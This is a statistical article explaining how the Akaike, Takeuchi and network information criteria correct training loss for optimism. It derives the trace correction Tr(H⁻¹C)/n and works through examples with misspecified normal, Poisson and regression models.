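# Correcting training loss for optimism: the Akaike, Takeuchi and network information criteria

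## Training loss, test loss and the gap between them

An information criterion is a formula for comparing statistical models fitted to the same data. It adds a correction to a model's average error on those data, because the model usually does better on them than on new data from the same source. The Akaike information criterion (AIC), the Takeuchi information criterion (TIC) and the network information criterion (NIC) all have this form. They need no held-out test set, so an analyst can use every example for fitting.

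People usually correct training loss to choose how complex a model should be. Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1994), in *Network Information Criterion*, describe two neural networks trained on a thousand examples, one with ten hidden units (the computing elements between input and output) and one with a hundred. The larger network may produce better outputs for the training examples but worse outputs for other inputs, in which case choosing by training performance would pick the wrong network.

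### Why the training loss comes out too low

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example. A model here means a family of distributions or predictors indexed by a vector θ of d parameters, and ℓ(θ, x) is the loss on example x when the parameters take the value θ. Most of the theory concerns the negative log-likelihood, or log loss:

ℓ(θ, x) = −log q_θ(x)

where q_θ(x) is the probability, or probability density, of x under the model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An outcome with probability 1/2 under the model costs 0.69 nats, and an outcome with probability 1/100 costs 4.6. If the task is to predict an outcome y from an input x, the loss becomes −log q_θ(y|x) and the rest of the argument stays the same.

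Maximum likelihood is the method of choosing the θ under which the observed data are most probable. This is the same as minimising the average log loss over the n examples. The minimiser is the fitted parameter, θ̂, and it has two different average losses:

training loss = (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ̂, xᵢ), over the n examples used for fitting

test loss = E[ℓ(θ̂, x)], over a new example x from the same distribution

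Many authors call the test loss the generalisation error. The best parameter, θ*, serves as a reference point. It minimises the expected loss L(θ) = E[ℓ(θ, x)] over the model family, whether or not the family contains the distribution that produced the data.

Because θ̂ minimises the training loss, it does at least as well as θ* on the training examples. Its expected loss on new examples is at least L(θ*), because θ* minimises the expected loss. The training loss of θ̂ therefore tends to lie below L(θ*) and its test loss above it.

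The simplest case is estimating a mean. Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and the loss is ½(x − θ)², which is the log loss of a unit-variance normal model up to a constant. The fitted parameter is then the sample mean, and the best parameter is μ, which has an expected loss of 0.5. For n = 10, the sample mean has an average training loss of 0.45 and an average test loss of 0.55. It fits its own ten points more closely than μ does, but the random variation that moved it away from μ doesn't help predict a new point.

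The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss for one fitted model. The criteria estimate only the optimism, which is the average of that gap over all training sets of size n from the same source. In the example the optimism is 0.1, but the gap varies between sets of ten points with a standard deviation of about 0.22 and is negative in more than a quarter of samples. It is negative when the ten points happen to lie unusually far apart, which makes the training loss high even at their own mean. Konishi's (小西, 2019) Japanese review of AIC's role in statistics, *情報量規準AICの統計科学に果たしてきた役割*, gives separate formulas for the bias with a particular data set and its average over repeated data sets.

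The classical definition of optimism in regression is slightly different. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of prediction error. Fixed-input error is the loss on new outcomes at the same inputs as in training. Random-input error is the loss on newly drawn inputs and their outcomes, which is the test loss defined above. Bradley Efron's optimism is the fixed-input error minus the expected training loss; the paper's main references for the concept include his papers of 1983 and 1986. The two kinds of error usually behave alike for smooth functions when there are many more examples than input features, but they can differ greatly when there are many features.

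### What log loss measures

With log loss, the test loss also has an interpretation as a distance from the truth. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how far a model distribution q_θ lies from the true distribution p. It is zero when the two coincide and positive otherwise. Two lines connect it to the expected loss:

KL(p‖q_θ) = E_p[log p(x)] − E_p[log q_θ(x)]

KL(p‖q_θ) = (a term without θ) + L(θ)

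The term without θ depends only on the true distribution, so it is the same for every candidate model. Expected log loss therefore ranks models in the same order as their divergence from the true distribution, and a difference of 0.01 nats in test loss between two models is an equal difference in divergence.

The term is also unknown, so an analyst can estimate which of two models is closer to the truth without learning how close either of them is. The model with the lowest corrected loss may still be poor if all the candidates are. For a loss that is not a log-likelihood, the test loss still measures the quality of prediction, but the connection to Kullback-Leibler divergence no longer holds in general.

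### Curvature and gradient spread

The size of the correction depends on how the loss changes as θ moves. For a single example, the gradient ∇ℓ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Three d × d matrices, each an average over examples, enter the theory:

- the Hessian, H = E_p[∇²ℓ(θ, x)], the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss, which measures its curvature;
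- the gradient covariance, C = E_p[∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇ℓ(θ, x)ᵀ], which measures how much the gradient differs from example to example;
- the Fisher matrix, F = E_q[∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇ℓ(θ, x)ᵀ], the same average as C but with outcomes drawn from the model q_θ.

The formula for C is strictly the second moment of the gradients, but at θ* it equals their covariance because the average gradient there is zero.

The formulas for C and F look almost identical, and the literature often confuses the two matrices. Some authors call C the "empirical Fisher" matrix, as if it were an estimate of F from data. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2020) reject the name in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*. For log loss, H, C and F coincide when the model distribution equals the data distribution, but otherwise C need not approach F however many examples there are. Their counterexample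 is estimating a mean with the loss used above. H and F both equal 1 whatever the variance σ² of the data, while C equals σ².

With one parameter, the expected loss can be pictured as a bowl with its lowest point at θ*. If the fitted parameter is a distance δ from θ*, the expected loss is higher by about ½Hδ², so an error of a given size matters more when the curvature H is larger. The spread of the gradients determines how large the error tends to be. At θ*, the gradients of individual examples vary with variance C, and their average over n examples has variance C/n.

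Curvature also affects the size of the error, because the same pull shifts the minimum less when the loss curves more sharply. The shift δ is roughly the net pull divided by H, so δ² averages about C/(nH²). An error of δ raises the test loss by about ½Hδ², so the expected increase is about ½ · C/(nH). Doubling H doubles the increase from a given error but divides the typical squared error by four, so the expected increase halves, which is why the correction contains the inverse of H. A second-order expansion of the loss shows that the training loss lies below L(θ*) by the same average amount, so the expected gap between training and test loss is about C/(nH).

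For the ten points with variance 1, this gives 0.1, the optimism found earlier. If the points had variance 4 and the analyst kept the unit-variance model, C would be 4 and the optimism would be 0.4.

With d parameters the ratio C/H becomes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of a matrix product, and the common form of the criteria is

corrected loss = training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n

When H and C are both diagonal, the trace term Tr(H⁻¹C) is the sum over parameters of Cⱼⱼ/Hⱼⱼ, each parameter's gradient variance divided by its curvature. If H = C, every ratio is 1 and the sum is d. This is why the trace term is called the "effective number of parameters". AIC uses d, which is correct for log loss when the model family contains the true distribution, while TIC and NIC keep the trace.

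Unlike H alone, the trace term does not depend on the units in which the parameters are measured. If a change of units makes a parameter's numerical value ten times larger, its gradient shrinks by a factor of 10, and its curvature and gradient variance both shrink by a factor of 100. The ratio stays the same, as it should, since a change of units does not affect the predictions. Thomas and colleagues make a related argument against predicting the generalisation gap from curvature alone. The gap exists because a finite sample differs from the distribution behind it. Estimating the gap therefore requires the size and direction of that difference as well as the sensitivity of the loss to it, and curvature gives only the sensitivity.

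H and C are not known exactly because both are averages over the true distribution at θ*. The usual solution is a plug-in estimate, which replaces them with averages over the training examples at θ̂. The formula also assumes that the model is regular, meaning that θ* is unique and H is invertible there, and that there are enough examples for θ̂ to be close to θ*.

### Origins and published scales

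Hirotugu Akaike presented his criterion (AIC) at a symposium in 1971. The proceedings appeared in 1973, and a fuller paper, *A new look at the statistical model identification*, followed in 1974. According to Cavanaugh and Neath (2019), AIC was the first model selection criterion to attract wide attention among statisticians.

Kei Takeuchi published the version with the trace in 1976, in a seven-page Japanese article meant to explain the mathematical basis of AIC. An English chapter based on it, *On the Problem of Model Selection Based on the Data* (Takeuchi, 2020), appeared later. In the meantime, English readers could find the criterion, under the name TIC, in work such as *Statistical Aspects of Model Selection* (Shibata, 1989).

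Noboru Murata, Shuji Yoshizawa and Shun-ichi Amari reached the same trace while working on neural networks. They published a short note in 1991 and a conference paper, *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks* (1992), before the full account of NIC in 1994. Thomas and colleagues describe the 1994 paper as a rediscovery of Takeuchi's criterion. Murata and colleagues cite Takeuchi's article, but for a warning about which models one may compare. They present NIC as generalising AIC to other losses and to model families that do not contain the truth.

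These authors use different symbols and scales. Statisticians mostly use −2 times the total log-likelihood of the sample, while the machine-learning papers use the average loss per example. The factor of 2 doesn't change which model scores best; Shibata calls it "only a convention". The table converts the main published forms to loss per example in nats.

| Quantity | Published form | Conversion | Per-example form |
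|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | −2 log-likelihood + 2d | divide by 2n | training loss + d/n |
| TIC, in Shibata and Konishi | −2 log-likelihood + 2 Tr(J⁻¹I) | divide by 2n; read J as H and I as C | training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n |
| NIC, in Murata and colleagues | training loss + Tr(GQ⁻¹)/t | read G as C, Q as H and t as n | training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n |
| Gap estimate, in Thomas and colleagues | Tr(H⁻¹C)/N | read N as n; add the training loss | training loss + Tr(H⁻¹C)/n |
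| Optimism of least squares, in Patil and colleagues | 2σ²d/n, in squared error | divide by 2σ² | d/n, the correction alone |

Shibata defines I and J for the whole sample, so each is n times its per-example counterpart, but the factors of n cancel inside the trace. In the last row, σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The 2 in that row arises because squared error lacks the factor 1/(2σ²) found in the log loss of a normal distribution with known variance, and it is unrelated to the 2 in AIC.

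For example, a model with 5 parameters and a total log-likelihood of −1,400 on 1,000 examples has an AIC of 2,800 + 10 = 2,810. Dividing by 2,000 gives 1.405 nats per example, the sum of a training loss of 1.400 and a correction of 0.005. At this sample size, a difference of 2 between two AIC values is 0.001 nats per example, though it may look substantial on the published scale.

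## How a second-order expansion gives the correction

The one-parameter argument in the previous section assumed without proof that, on average, the training loss falls as far below L(θ*) as the test loss rises above it. The derivation below justifies that assumption and covers any number of parameters. We write L̂(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples at the parameter value θ, so the training loss is L̂(θ̂) and the test loss is L(θ̂). A new training set changes the function L̂ but not L.

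### Splitting the gap into three parts

Both L̂ and θ̂ depend on the training examples, which makes the gap hard to average directly. The remedy is to go by way of θ*, which doesn't depend on them. Adding and subtracting the two losses of θ* gives an exact identity:

L(θ̂) − L̂(θ̂) = [L̂(θ*) − L̂(θ̂)] + [L(θ*) − L̂(θ*)] + [L(θ̂) − L(θ*)]

In order, the brackets contain

- the training advantage, by which θ̂ beats θ* on the training examples;
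- the chance difference between the expected loss of θ* and its average loss on these particular examples;
- the shortfall, by which θ̂ does worse than θ* on new examples.

Kitagawa (2025), in *Information Criterion for the Gaussian and/or Laplace Distribution Models*, uses the same split for total log-likelihoods, with the signs reversed.

For example, suppose that 1.2, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.3 are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the loss is ½(x − θ)². The fitted parameter is their mean, 0.5. Its training loss is 0.1875 and its test loss is 0.625, so the gap is 0.4375. The best parameter, 0, has a loss of 0.3125 on the four numbers and an expected loss of 0.5. The gap is therefore the sum of a training advantage of 0.125, a chance difference of 0.1875 and a shortfall of 0.125.

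The chance difference averages to zero over training sets, for every n. Since θ* is fixed, each ℓ(θ*, xᵢ) has expectation L(θ*), and so does their average. This step assumes that the training examples and the new examples come from the same distribution. The argument would fail for θ̂, which depends on the training examples.

The chance difference drops out because its mean is zero. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, instead drop it by appeal to the law of large numbers, the theorem that a sample average approaches its expectation as n grows. That reason alone is too weak, because the chance difference shrinks only like 1/√n while the correction shrinks like 1/n, so a large sample doesn't make the chance difference negligible beside the correction.

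The chance difference can be large in a single training set. For ten points from a normal distribution with variance 1, its standard deviation is 0.22, as large as that of the whole gap and more than twice the optimism of 0.1. When losses are summed over the sample instead of averaged, the variance of the chance difference grows in proportion to n. With 1,600 normal examples, the total chance difference has a standard deviation of about 28, while the average Kitagawa wants to measure is about 2. He therefore leaves it out when he simulates the optimism, and averages only the training advantage and the shortfall.

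### Two expansions, each around a minimum

Write δ = θ̂ − θ* for the error of the fitted parameter. If the expected loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion around θ* gives

L(θ̂) = L(θ*) + ∇L(θ*)ᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ + (terms of third order in δ)

Because θ* minimises L and lies in the interior of the parameter space, the gradient ∇L(θ*) is zero and the linear term disappears. The shortfall is therefore approximately ½δᵀHδ, the many-parameter form of the ½Hδ² in the previous section. If θ* lay on the boundary, the gradient might not be zero.

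For the training advantage the function is L̂, which has its minimum at θ̂ and not at θ*. The convenient point for the expansion is therefore θ̂, as in the derivation that *Information-Corrected Estimation* (2018) adapts from Konishi and Kitagawa:

L̂(θ*) = L̂(θ̂) − ∇L̂(θ̂)ᵀδ + ½δᵀĤδ + (terms of third order in δ)

Here Ĥ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss at θ̂. The linear term disappears again, this time because θ̂ minimises the training loss. If the optimiser stopped early, the gradient would not be zero and the linear term would remain.

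By the law of large numbers, Ĥ approaches H as n grows, so the training advantage is also about ½δᵀHδ. It therefore approximately equals the shortfall for each training set, not only on average. A sample that pulls θ̂ unusually far from θ* lowers the training loss and raises the test loss by about the same amount. With the four numbers above, both were 0.125.

The errors in these approximations are small for large n. A typical δ has size n^(−1/2), so the quadratic terms have size 1/n and the third-order terms n^(−3/2). Replacing Ĥ by H changes a second derivative by about n^(−1/2), which also becomes n^(−3/2) when multiplied by two factors of δ. *An information criterion for model selection with missing data via complete-data divergence* (2015) tracks the orders in this way, and Murata and colleagues give a remainder of the same order in their theorem on the generalisation gap. This argument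 assumes that the number of parameters d is fixed. If d grows with n, so does the number of neglected terms, and their sum may not be small.

It remains to average δᵀHδ over training sets. The expression is a single number, which equals the trace of the matrix Hδδᵀ. With two parameters, for example, both equal H₁₁δ₁² + 2H₁₂δ₁δ₂ + H₂₂δ₂². Since H is fixed, the average acts only on δδᵀ:

E[½δᵀHδ] = ½ Tr(H · E[δδᵀ]) ≈ ½ Tr(H · parameter covariance)

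The last step ignores the bias of θ̂. Maximum likelihood estimates often have a bias, but in regular models it has size 1/n, so its square is only 1/n². The training advantage and the shortfall each contribute ½ Tr(H · parameter covariance), which gives

optimism ≈ Tr(H · parameter covariance)

### The covariance of the fitted parameter

The parameter covariance describes how θ̂ would vary from one training set to another. There is usually no formula for θ̂, but the condition that it minimises the training loss is enough to approximate its covariance.

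Let ĝ be the average gradient of the training examples at θ*, that is, ∇L̂(θ*). Expanding the gradient of the training loss around θ* and setting it to zero at θ̂ gives

0 = ∇L̂(θ̂) ≈ ĝ + Hδ, and therefore δ ≈ −H⁻¹ĝ

This is the step that requires an invertible H. In a direction with no curvature, the gradient doesn't determine how far the minimum moves.

The average gradient ĝ has mean zero, because the expected gradient at θ* is zero. (This assumes that the derivative of the expected loss equals the expectation of the derivative.) If the examples are independent, the covariance of their average is the covariance of one gradient divided by n, which is C/n. The central limit theorem adds that ĝ is approximately normal for large n. Multiplying a random vector by a matrix A changes its covariance from V to AVAᵀ. With A = −H⁻¹ and V = C/n, the result is

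parameter covariance ≈ H⁻¹CH⁻¹/n

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. Geyer (2013) explains the name in *5601 Notes*, a set of course notes on the formula, by comparing the gradient covariance to a piece of ham between two pieces of bread. With one parameter, the formula reduces to C/(nH²), the expression in the previous section.

The formula matters most when the model is wrong. Classical theory assumed that the true distribution belonged to the model family, and gave the covariance as the inverse of the Fisher matrix, divided by n. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, asked whether the estimate still converges to something meaningful, and is still approximately normal, without that assumption. He credits Berk and Huber with independently studying convergence before him. Huber had given very general conditions under which the maximum likelihood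 estimate converges to a definite limit even if the model is incorrect.

That limit is θ*, which for log loss gives the member of the family closest to the truth. θ* replaces the true parameter and the sandwich replaces the inverse Fisher matrix, and Geyer finds it remarkable that so little of the theory has to change. The replacement also matters in practice beyond information criteria, since White shows that the standard likelihood-based tests are invalid under misspecification.

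The argument also works for losses other than log loss. Murata and colleagues prove the same covariance formula for a general loss, using the same expansion and the central limit theorem. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) uses the normal limit directly, writing the quadratic terms with random vectors that have the sandwich covariance and then taking their expectations. But the expectation of a quadratic term depends only on that covariance, so the correction does not depend on the distribution being normal.

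Putting the covariance into the expression for the optimism cancels one of the two inverses:

Tr(H · H⁻¹CH⁻¹)/n = Tr(CH⁻¹)/n = Tr(H⁻¹C)/n

The last equality holds because the trace of a product stays the same when the two factors change places.

Suppose, for example, a model has two parameters, with curvatures 4 and 1, gradient variances 4 and 3, and no off-diagonal entries in H or C. With n = 100, the variances of the fitted parameters are 4/(16 · 100) = 0.0025 and 3/(1 · 100) = 0.03. Multiplying each by its curvature gives 0.01 and 0.03, which add up to an optimism of about 0.04 nats per example. The trace term is 4, twice the number of parameters.

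### Fitting a mean, where the formula is exact

The second-order expansion is exact for the loss ½(x − θ)², because the loss is quadratic in θ. Its second derivative is 1 for every example, so Ĥ = H = 1 in every sample. The fitted parameter is the sample mean x̄. If the examples are independent with mean μ and variance s², then δ = x̄ − μ and E[δ²] = s²/n, whatever their distribution.

The loss of μ has an expectation of ½s², both on the training examples and on new ones. The training advantage and the shortfall are each exactly ½δ², with an average of ½s²/n. Therefore

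expected training loss = ½s²(1 − 1/n)

expected test loss = ½s²(1 + 1/n)

optimism = s²/n

As in the previous section, C equals the variance of the data, s², so Tr(H⁻¹C)/n is also s²/n. The two agree even for n = 1, where the model fits the single point perfectly, with a training loss of 0, and the expected loss on a second point is s². The formula remains exact when s² differs from 1 or the data are not normal, even though the unit-variance normal model behind the loss is then wrong.

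In several dimensions, as in the example of Thomas and colleagues, H is the identity matrix and C is the covariance matrix of the data. The trace term is then the sum of the variances. For three measurements with variances 4, 1 and 0.25, it is 5.25, while the parameter count is 3.

The same example shows what happens when the independence assumption fails. If an analyst accidentally copies every record once, so that the n = 20 records contain only ten independent values, the sample mean and both losses don't change. The optimism is therefore still s²/10, but the formula with n = 20 gives s²/20, which is half the correct value.

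Stopping the optimiser early has the opposite effect. If the search starts at θ = 0 and stops halfway to the sample mean, the parameter is ½x̄. It depends half as strongly on the data, so its optimism is s²/(2n). The formula assumes a completed minimisation, so it overcorrects by a factor of two.

A boundary can also halve the optimism. Suppose the analyst allows only θ ≥ 0 and the data are normal with mean 0. In half of all samples, the sample mean is negative and the fitted parameter is 0, which is the best value, so the training advantage and the shortfall are both zero. In the other half, they are as before. The optimism is again s²/(2n), even though the loss is smooth and θ* is unique.

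### How many examples are enough

Outside such exact cases, the derivation gives only a large-n limit. Geyer points out that such a theorem doesn't show whether the approximation is good at the n an analyst has, and he recommends checking by simulation. Kitagawa ran such a simulation for two models, a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance and a Laplace distribution with unknown centre and scale. The Laplace distribution is symmetric like the normal but has a sharp peak and heavier tails. He fitted each model to data from each distribution, using up to a hundred million simulated data sets for the normal model. The table gives n times the optimism, which the trace term should match for large n.

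| Model | Data | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 | n = 1,600 | Trace term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2.272 | 2.061 | 2.015 | 2.006 | 2 |
| Normal | Laplace | 3.874 | 3.574 | 3.516 | 3.502 | 3.5 |
| Laplace | Laplace | 2.274 | 2.096 | 2.043 | 2.021 | 2 |
| Laplace | Normal | 2.254 | 2.151 | 2.149 | 2.120 | 2.14 |

At n = 25 the trace term is too small by 5 to 12 per cent, and at n = 100 by no more than about 5 per cent. For large n, it is as accurate for the normal model fitted to Laplace data as for the other models, even though the normal model is misspecified.

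For the normal model and normal data, n times the optimism is 2n/(n − 3). At n = 25 this is 2.27, with 1.04 from the training advantage and 1.23 from the shortfall. Of the 0.27 excess over 2, 0.23 comes from the loss on new data. The excess arises from the third-order terms that the expansion neglects. Underestimating the variance raises the loss on new data more than overestimating it by the same amount, because the fitted distribution is then too narrow and new points fall far out in its tails.

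With three examples or fewer, the formula 2n/(n − 3) no longer applies because the expected test loss is infinite. A few training sets with a tiny fitted variance dominate the average. In some models, the expected test loss is infinite at every sample size. For example, a model of a fair coin might use the observed fraction of heads as its fitted probability of heads. If all n tosses come up heads, the model gives tails a probability of zero, and its test loss is infinite. The optimism is therefore infinite, strictly speaking, while Tr(H⁻¹C)/n equals 1/n. For n = 100, the chance that all tosses agree is about 10⁻³⁰, so the formula still works well for any sample an analyst will see. But a rigorous proof about averages needs a further condition to control such rare samples, because the central limit theorem alone doesn't exclude them.

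The Laplace model's loss violates the smoothness assumption. Apart from a term that doesn't depend on the centre ξ, the loss is |x − ξ|/τ, where τ is the scale. As a function of ξ, this is two straight lines that meet in a kink at x, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at x, where it doesn't exist. Kitagawa therefore finds a singular Hessian and concludes that TIC is undefined for this model.

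The expected loss is smoother than the loss of any one example because it averages over kinks at many positions. Its curvature in ξ is 2g(ξ)/τ, where g(ξ) is the density of the data at ξ. Using this curvature for H gives trace terms of 2 for Laplace data and π − 1, or about 2.14, for normal data, as shown in the last two rows of the table. Both are close to the simulated values. So the correction exists for this model, but an analyst can't estimate it by averaging second derivatives over the training examples.

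The kinks seem to slow the convergence. When both model and data are Laplace, the excess over the trace term falls by about half each time n quadruples, from 0.096 to 0.043 to 0.021, whereas for the normal model it falls by roughly three quarters.

### The assumptions

The derivation of Tr(H⁻¹C)/n rests on these conditions:

1. The training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and new examples come from the same distribution.
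2. The number of parameters d stays fixed while n grows.
3. The best parameter θ* is unique and lies in the interior of the parameter space.
4. The loss is smooth enough near θ* for a second-order expansion, and its gradients have a finite covariance.
5. The Hessian H is invertible at θ*.
6. The fitted parameter θ̂ really minimises the training loss.

The last condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The expansions require only that the gradient be zero at θ̂ and that θ̂ be close to θ*, so a local minimum near θ* is enough. Geyer notes that for some models a local optimum is the better estimate, because the global optimum doesn't approach the right value as the sample grows.

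The derivation allows a misspecified model because it uses θ* only as the minimiser of the expected loss, and every model family that meets the conditions above has one. Naganuma and colleagues likewise require a unique minimiser but explicitly allow misspecification. Correctness matters only for the further step of replacing the trace term with d, as AIC does.

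## AIC and TIC: correct and incorrect models

When the model family contains the distribution that produced the data, H and C are equal (the information matrix equality), so the trace term Tr(H⁻¹C) equals AIC's parameter count d.

### The information matrix equality

The proof needs little more than the fact that probabilities add up to one. For every value of θ,

∫ q_θ(x) dx = 1

Burnham and Anderson (2002), in *Model Selection and Multimodel Inference*, obtain the equality by differentiating this identity twice. The right-hand side is constant, so its derivative is zero. Since ℓ = −log q_θ, the gradient of the density q_θ is −q_θ∇ℓ, and the first differentiation gives

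∫ q_θ(x) ∇ℓ(θ, x) dx = 0

The average gradient is therefore zero when the outcomes come from the model itself. Differentiating again, with the product rule, gives

∫ q_θ(x) ∇²ℓ(θ, x) dx − ∫ q_θ(x) ∇ℓ(θ, x) ∇ℓ(θ, x)ᵀ dx = 0

The second integral is the Fisher matrix F, so the first equals F too. This holds at every θ and doesn't depend on the data, because both integrals average over outcomes from the model. H and C average the same two expressions over the true distribution p instead. If p equals q_θ at the best parameter θ*, then H = C = F. H⁻¹C is then the identity matrix, its trace is d, and the correction is d/n.

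A biased coin illustrates the equality. Suppose the probability of heads is 0.2, both in the model and in reality. The gradient is −5 after heads and 1.25 after tails, so C = 0.2 · 25 + 0.8 · 1.5625 = 6.25. The second derivative is 25 after heads and 1.5625 after tails, so its average is also 6.25.

Both differentiations move a derivative inside an integral, which is not always valid. This step fails for a uniform distribution between 0 and θ, because the range of possible outcomes changes with θ. The loss is log θ for every possible outcome, so its gradient is always 1/θ and can't average to zero.

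The equality also depends on the log loss and its scale. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so the trace term becomes 2d. The optimism also doubles, so Tr(H⁻¹C)/n is still correct but d/n is not.

### What AIC counts and what it assumes

The d in AIC includes every number that the fit adjusts. A straight line fitted by least squares has three such numbers, the slope, the intercept and the noise variance, though the variance is not counted if it is known in advance. For normal errors, Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, write AIC as n log σ̂² + 2d, where σ̂² is the average squared residual, and note that d must include the intercept and the variance. Dividing by 2n gives ½ log σ̂² + d/n per example, apart from a constant.

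AIC and TIC both estimate the test loss, which is a sensible basis for ranking models even if all of them are wrong. Only AIC's use of d to correct for optimism requires a correct model. Some authors write that information criteria work only if one of the candidate models is true, but this confuses what the criteria estimate with how they correct for optimism.

*A Note on AIC and TIC for Model Selection* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the average of TIC approaches the expected test loss under conditions on the smoothness of the loss and on the moments of its derivatives and of θ̂. For AIC, the theorem adds the condition that the difference between C and H vanishes as n grows. Earlier proofs, including Burnham and Anderson's, took for granted that rare samples do not spoil the averages. Li and colleagues prove this by assuming that √n(θ̂ − θ*) has a bounded fourth moment. Their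 theorem covers weakly dependent time series as well as independent examples.

Recent papers state AIC's condition differently. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data*, require candidates that contain the true model or approximate it well. *A regularization-independent Information Criterion for correlated data* (2026) assumes a correct or over-specified model. An over-specified family, such as quadratic curves for data scattered around a straight line, contains the true model but has more parameters than it needs. The equality still holds at θ*, where the quadratic coefficient is zero, and that coefficient counts as a full parameter because estimating it still fits noise. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) draws the same distinction between the criteria as the theorem does, with TIC staying valid under misspecification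 if the usual regularity conditions hold.

The assumption that the model is correct is stronger than it looks, because it applies to every model being compared. If the largest candidate is correct and all its effects are real, the smaller ones omit some of those effects and are usually wrong. Reschenhofer (2026), in *Bandwidth selection with a frequency-domain version of the AIC*, notes that a comparison by AIC implicitly treats every candidate as correct, even the trivial model with no parameters.

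The parameter count can still be the right penalty when the model is wrong. For example, a normal model with unit variance and unknown mean has one parameter, and its trace term is also 1 for any data with variance 1, even if the data aren't normally distributed.

### A normal model for data that are not normal

The most familiar model in statistics, a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance v, shows how far the count can be off. Its loss is

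ℓ = ½ log(2πv) + (x − μ)²/(2v)

At the best parameter, μ and v are the mean and variance of the data, whatever their distribution. The gradient has two components:

- −(x − μ)/v for the mean;
- 1/(2v) − (x − μ)²/(2v²) for the variance.

Differentiating again and averaging gives curvatures of 1/v for μ and 1/(2v²) for v. The off-diagonal entry of H is the average of (x − μ)/v², which is zero. H is therefore diagonal, and the trace term is the sum over the two parameters of gradient variance divided by curvature.

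For the mean, the gradient variance is v/v² = 1/v, the same as the curvature, so the ratio is 1. For the variance parameter, the gradient varies because (x − μ)² varies. Its spread depends on the kurtosis, κ = E[(x − μ)⁴]/v², a measure of how heavy the tails are. The variance of (x − μ)² is (κ − 1)v², so the gradient variance is (κ − 1)/(4v²) and the ratio is (κ − 1)/2. Therefore

Tr(H⁻¹C) = 1 + (κ − 1)/2 = (κ + 1)/2

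Normal data have κ = 3, which gives AIC's count of 2. The table shows four distributions, with corrections in nats per example for n = 100.

| Data | Kurtosis | Trace term | Correction with the trace | AIC's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| Normal | 3 | 2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Laplace | 6 | 3.5 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom | 9 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

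In heavy-tailed data, a few extreme points largely determine the fitted variance, so it changes a lot from one training set to another and generalises worse than AIC's parameter count of 2 implies. AIC's correction is therefore too small, by 0.015 nats for the Laplace data in the table. Uniform data have no tails, and their variance is unusually easy to estimate, so AIC's correction is too large, by 0.006 nats in the table.

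Skewness makes the off-diagonal entries of C non-zero, but they do not affect the trace because H is diagonal. A skewed distribution with a kurtosis of 3 therefore has a trace term of 2, so AIC's correction is right even though the normal model is wrong. Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom or fewer has an infinite kurtosis, so the gradient covariance is infinite and the derivation of the correction fails.

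### Regression, counts and correlated measurements

In regression, the trace term usually differs from the number of coefficients because the noise is modelled incorrectly. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line by least squares, assuming the noise is equally large everywhere, but it grows towards both ends of the input range. Points at the ends have the most influence on the slope, so the noisiest points influence the fit most and the trace term exceeds the number of coefficients. If the noise is largest in the middle instead, the most influential points are the least noisy and the trace term is smaller.

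Suppose the input is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the model has two coefficients and a fixed noise variance of 1. If the true variance is 1 everywhere, the trace term is 2. If the true variance is 1.4 at the ends and 0.2 in the middle, the trace term is 2.4. If it is 0.2 at the ends and 2.6 in the middle, the trace term is 1.2. The average variance is 1 in all three cases, so checking only the overall noise level would not reveal the difference.

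Thomas and colleagues describe a related case, regression with several outputs. H and F are equal and depend only on the inputs, while C also depends on the noise in each output. If every output has the same independent noise, C is proportional to H. They add that H = F for all generalised linear models, including logistic regression. In these models, misspecifying the noise makes C differ from H and F, which remain equal.

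A Poisson model, the standard choice for counts, has a variance equal to its mean. Real counts often vary more than this, which statisticians call overdispersion. If the data have mean m and variance s², the curvature for the mean parameter is 1/m and the gradient variance is s²/m², so the trace term is s²/m. For counts with a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, the trace term is 3, although the model has only one parameter.

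Ignoring correlation can have an even larger effect. Physicists who simulate the strong nuclear force on a lattice sometimes fit correlated measurements as if they were independent, because using the full covariance matrix can make the fit unstable. *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023) finds that AIC does not apply to such a fit, even if the model for the means is correct, and uses TIC instead. Suppose each simulation run yields ten perfectly correlated measurements with variance 1, and the model assumes one common mean and independent errors. Per run, the curvature is 10 and the gradient variance is 100, so the trace term is 10 even though the model has only one parameter.

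### A bound on the difference

These examples raise the question of how wrong a model must be before H and C differ noticeably. Thomas and colleagues prove a bound in terms of the chi-square divergence, a measure of the distance between the true distribution and the model:

D = ∫ (p(x) − q_θ(x))² / q_θ(x) dx

Their result is

‖F − H‖² ≤ β₁D and ‖F − C‖² ≤ β₂D

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. The constants β₁ and β₂ are upper limits on the average of that sum, under the model, for the second-derivative matrix and for the product ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ. When D is zero, all three matrices coincide.

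The distance between C and H matters most for the trace. The paper gives the constant β₁ + β₂ for this distance, but its proof leaves out a cross term that can be positive or negative. The triangle inequality gives the constant (√β₁ + √β₂)², which holds whatever the sign of that term and is at most twice as large as β₁ + β₂.

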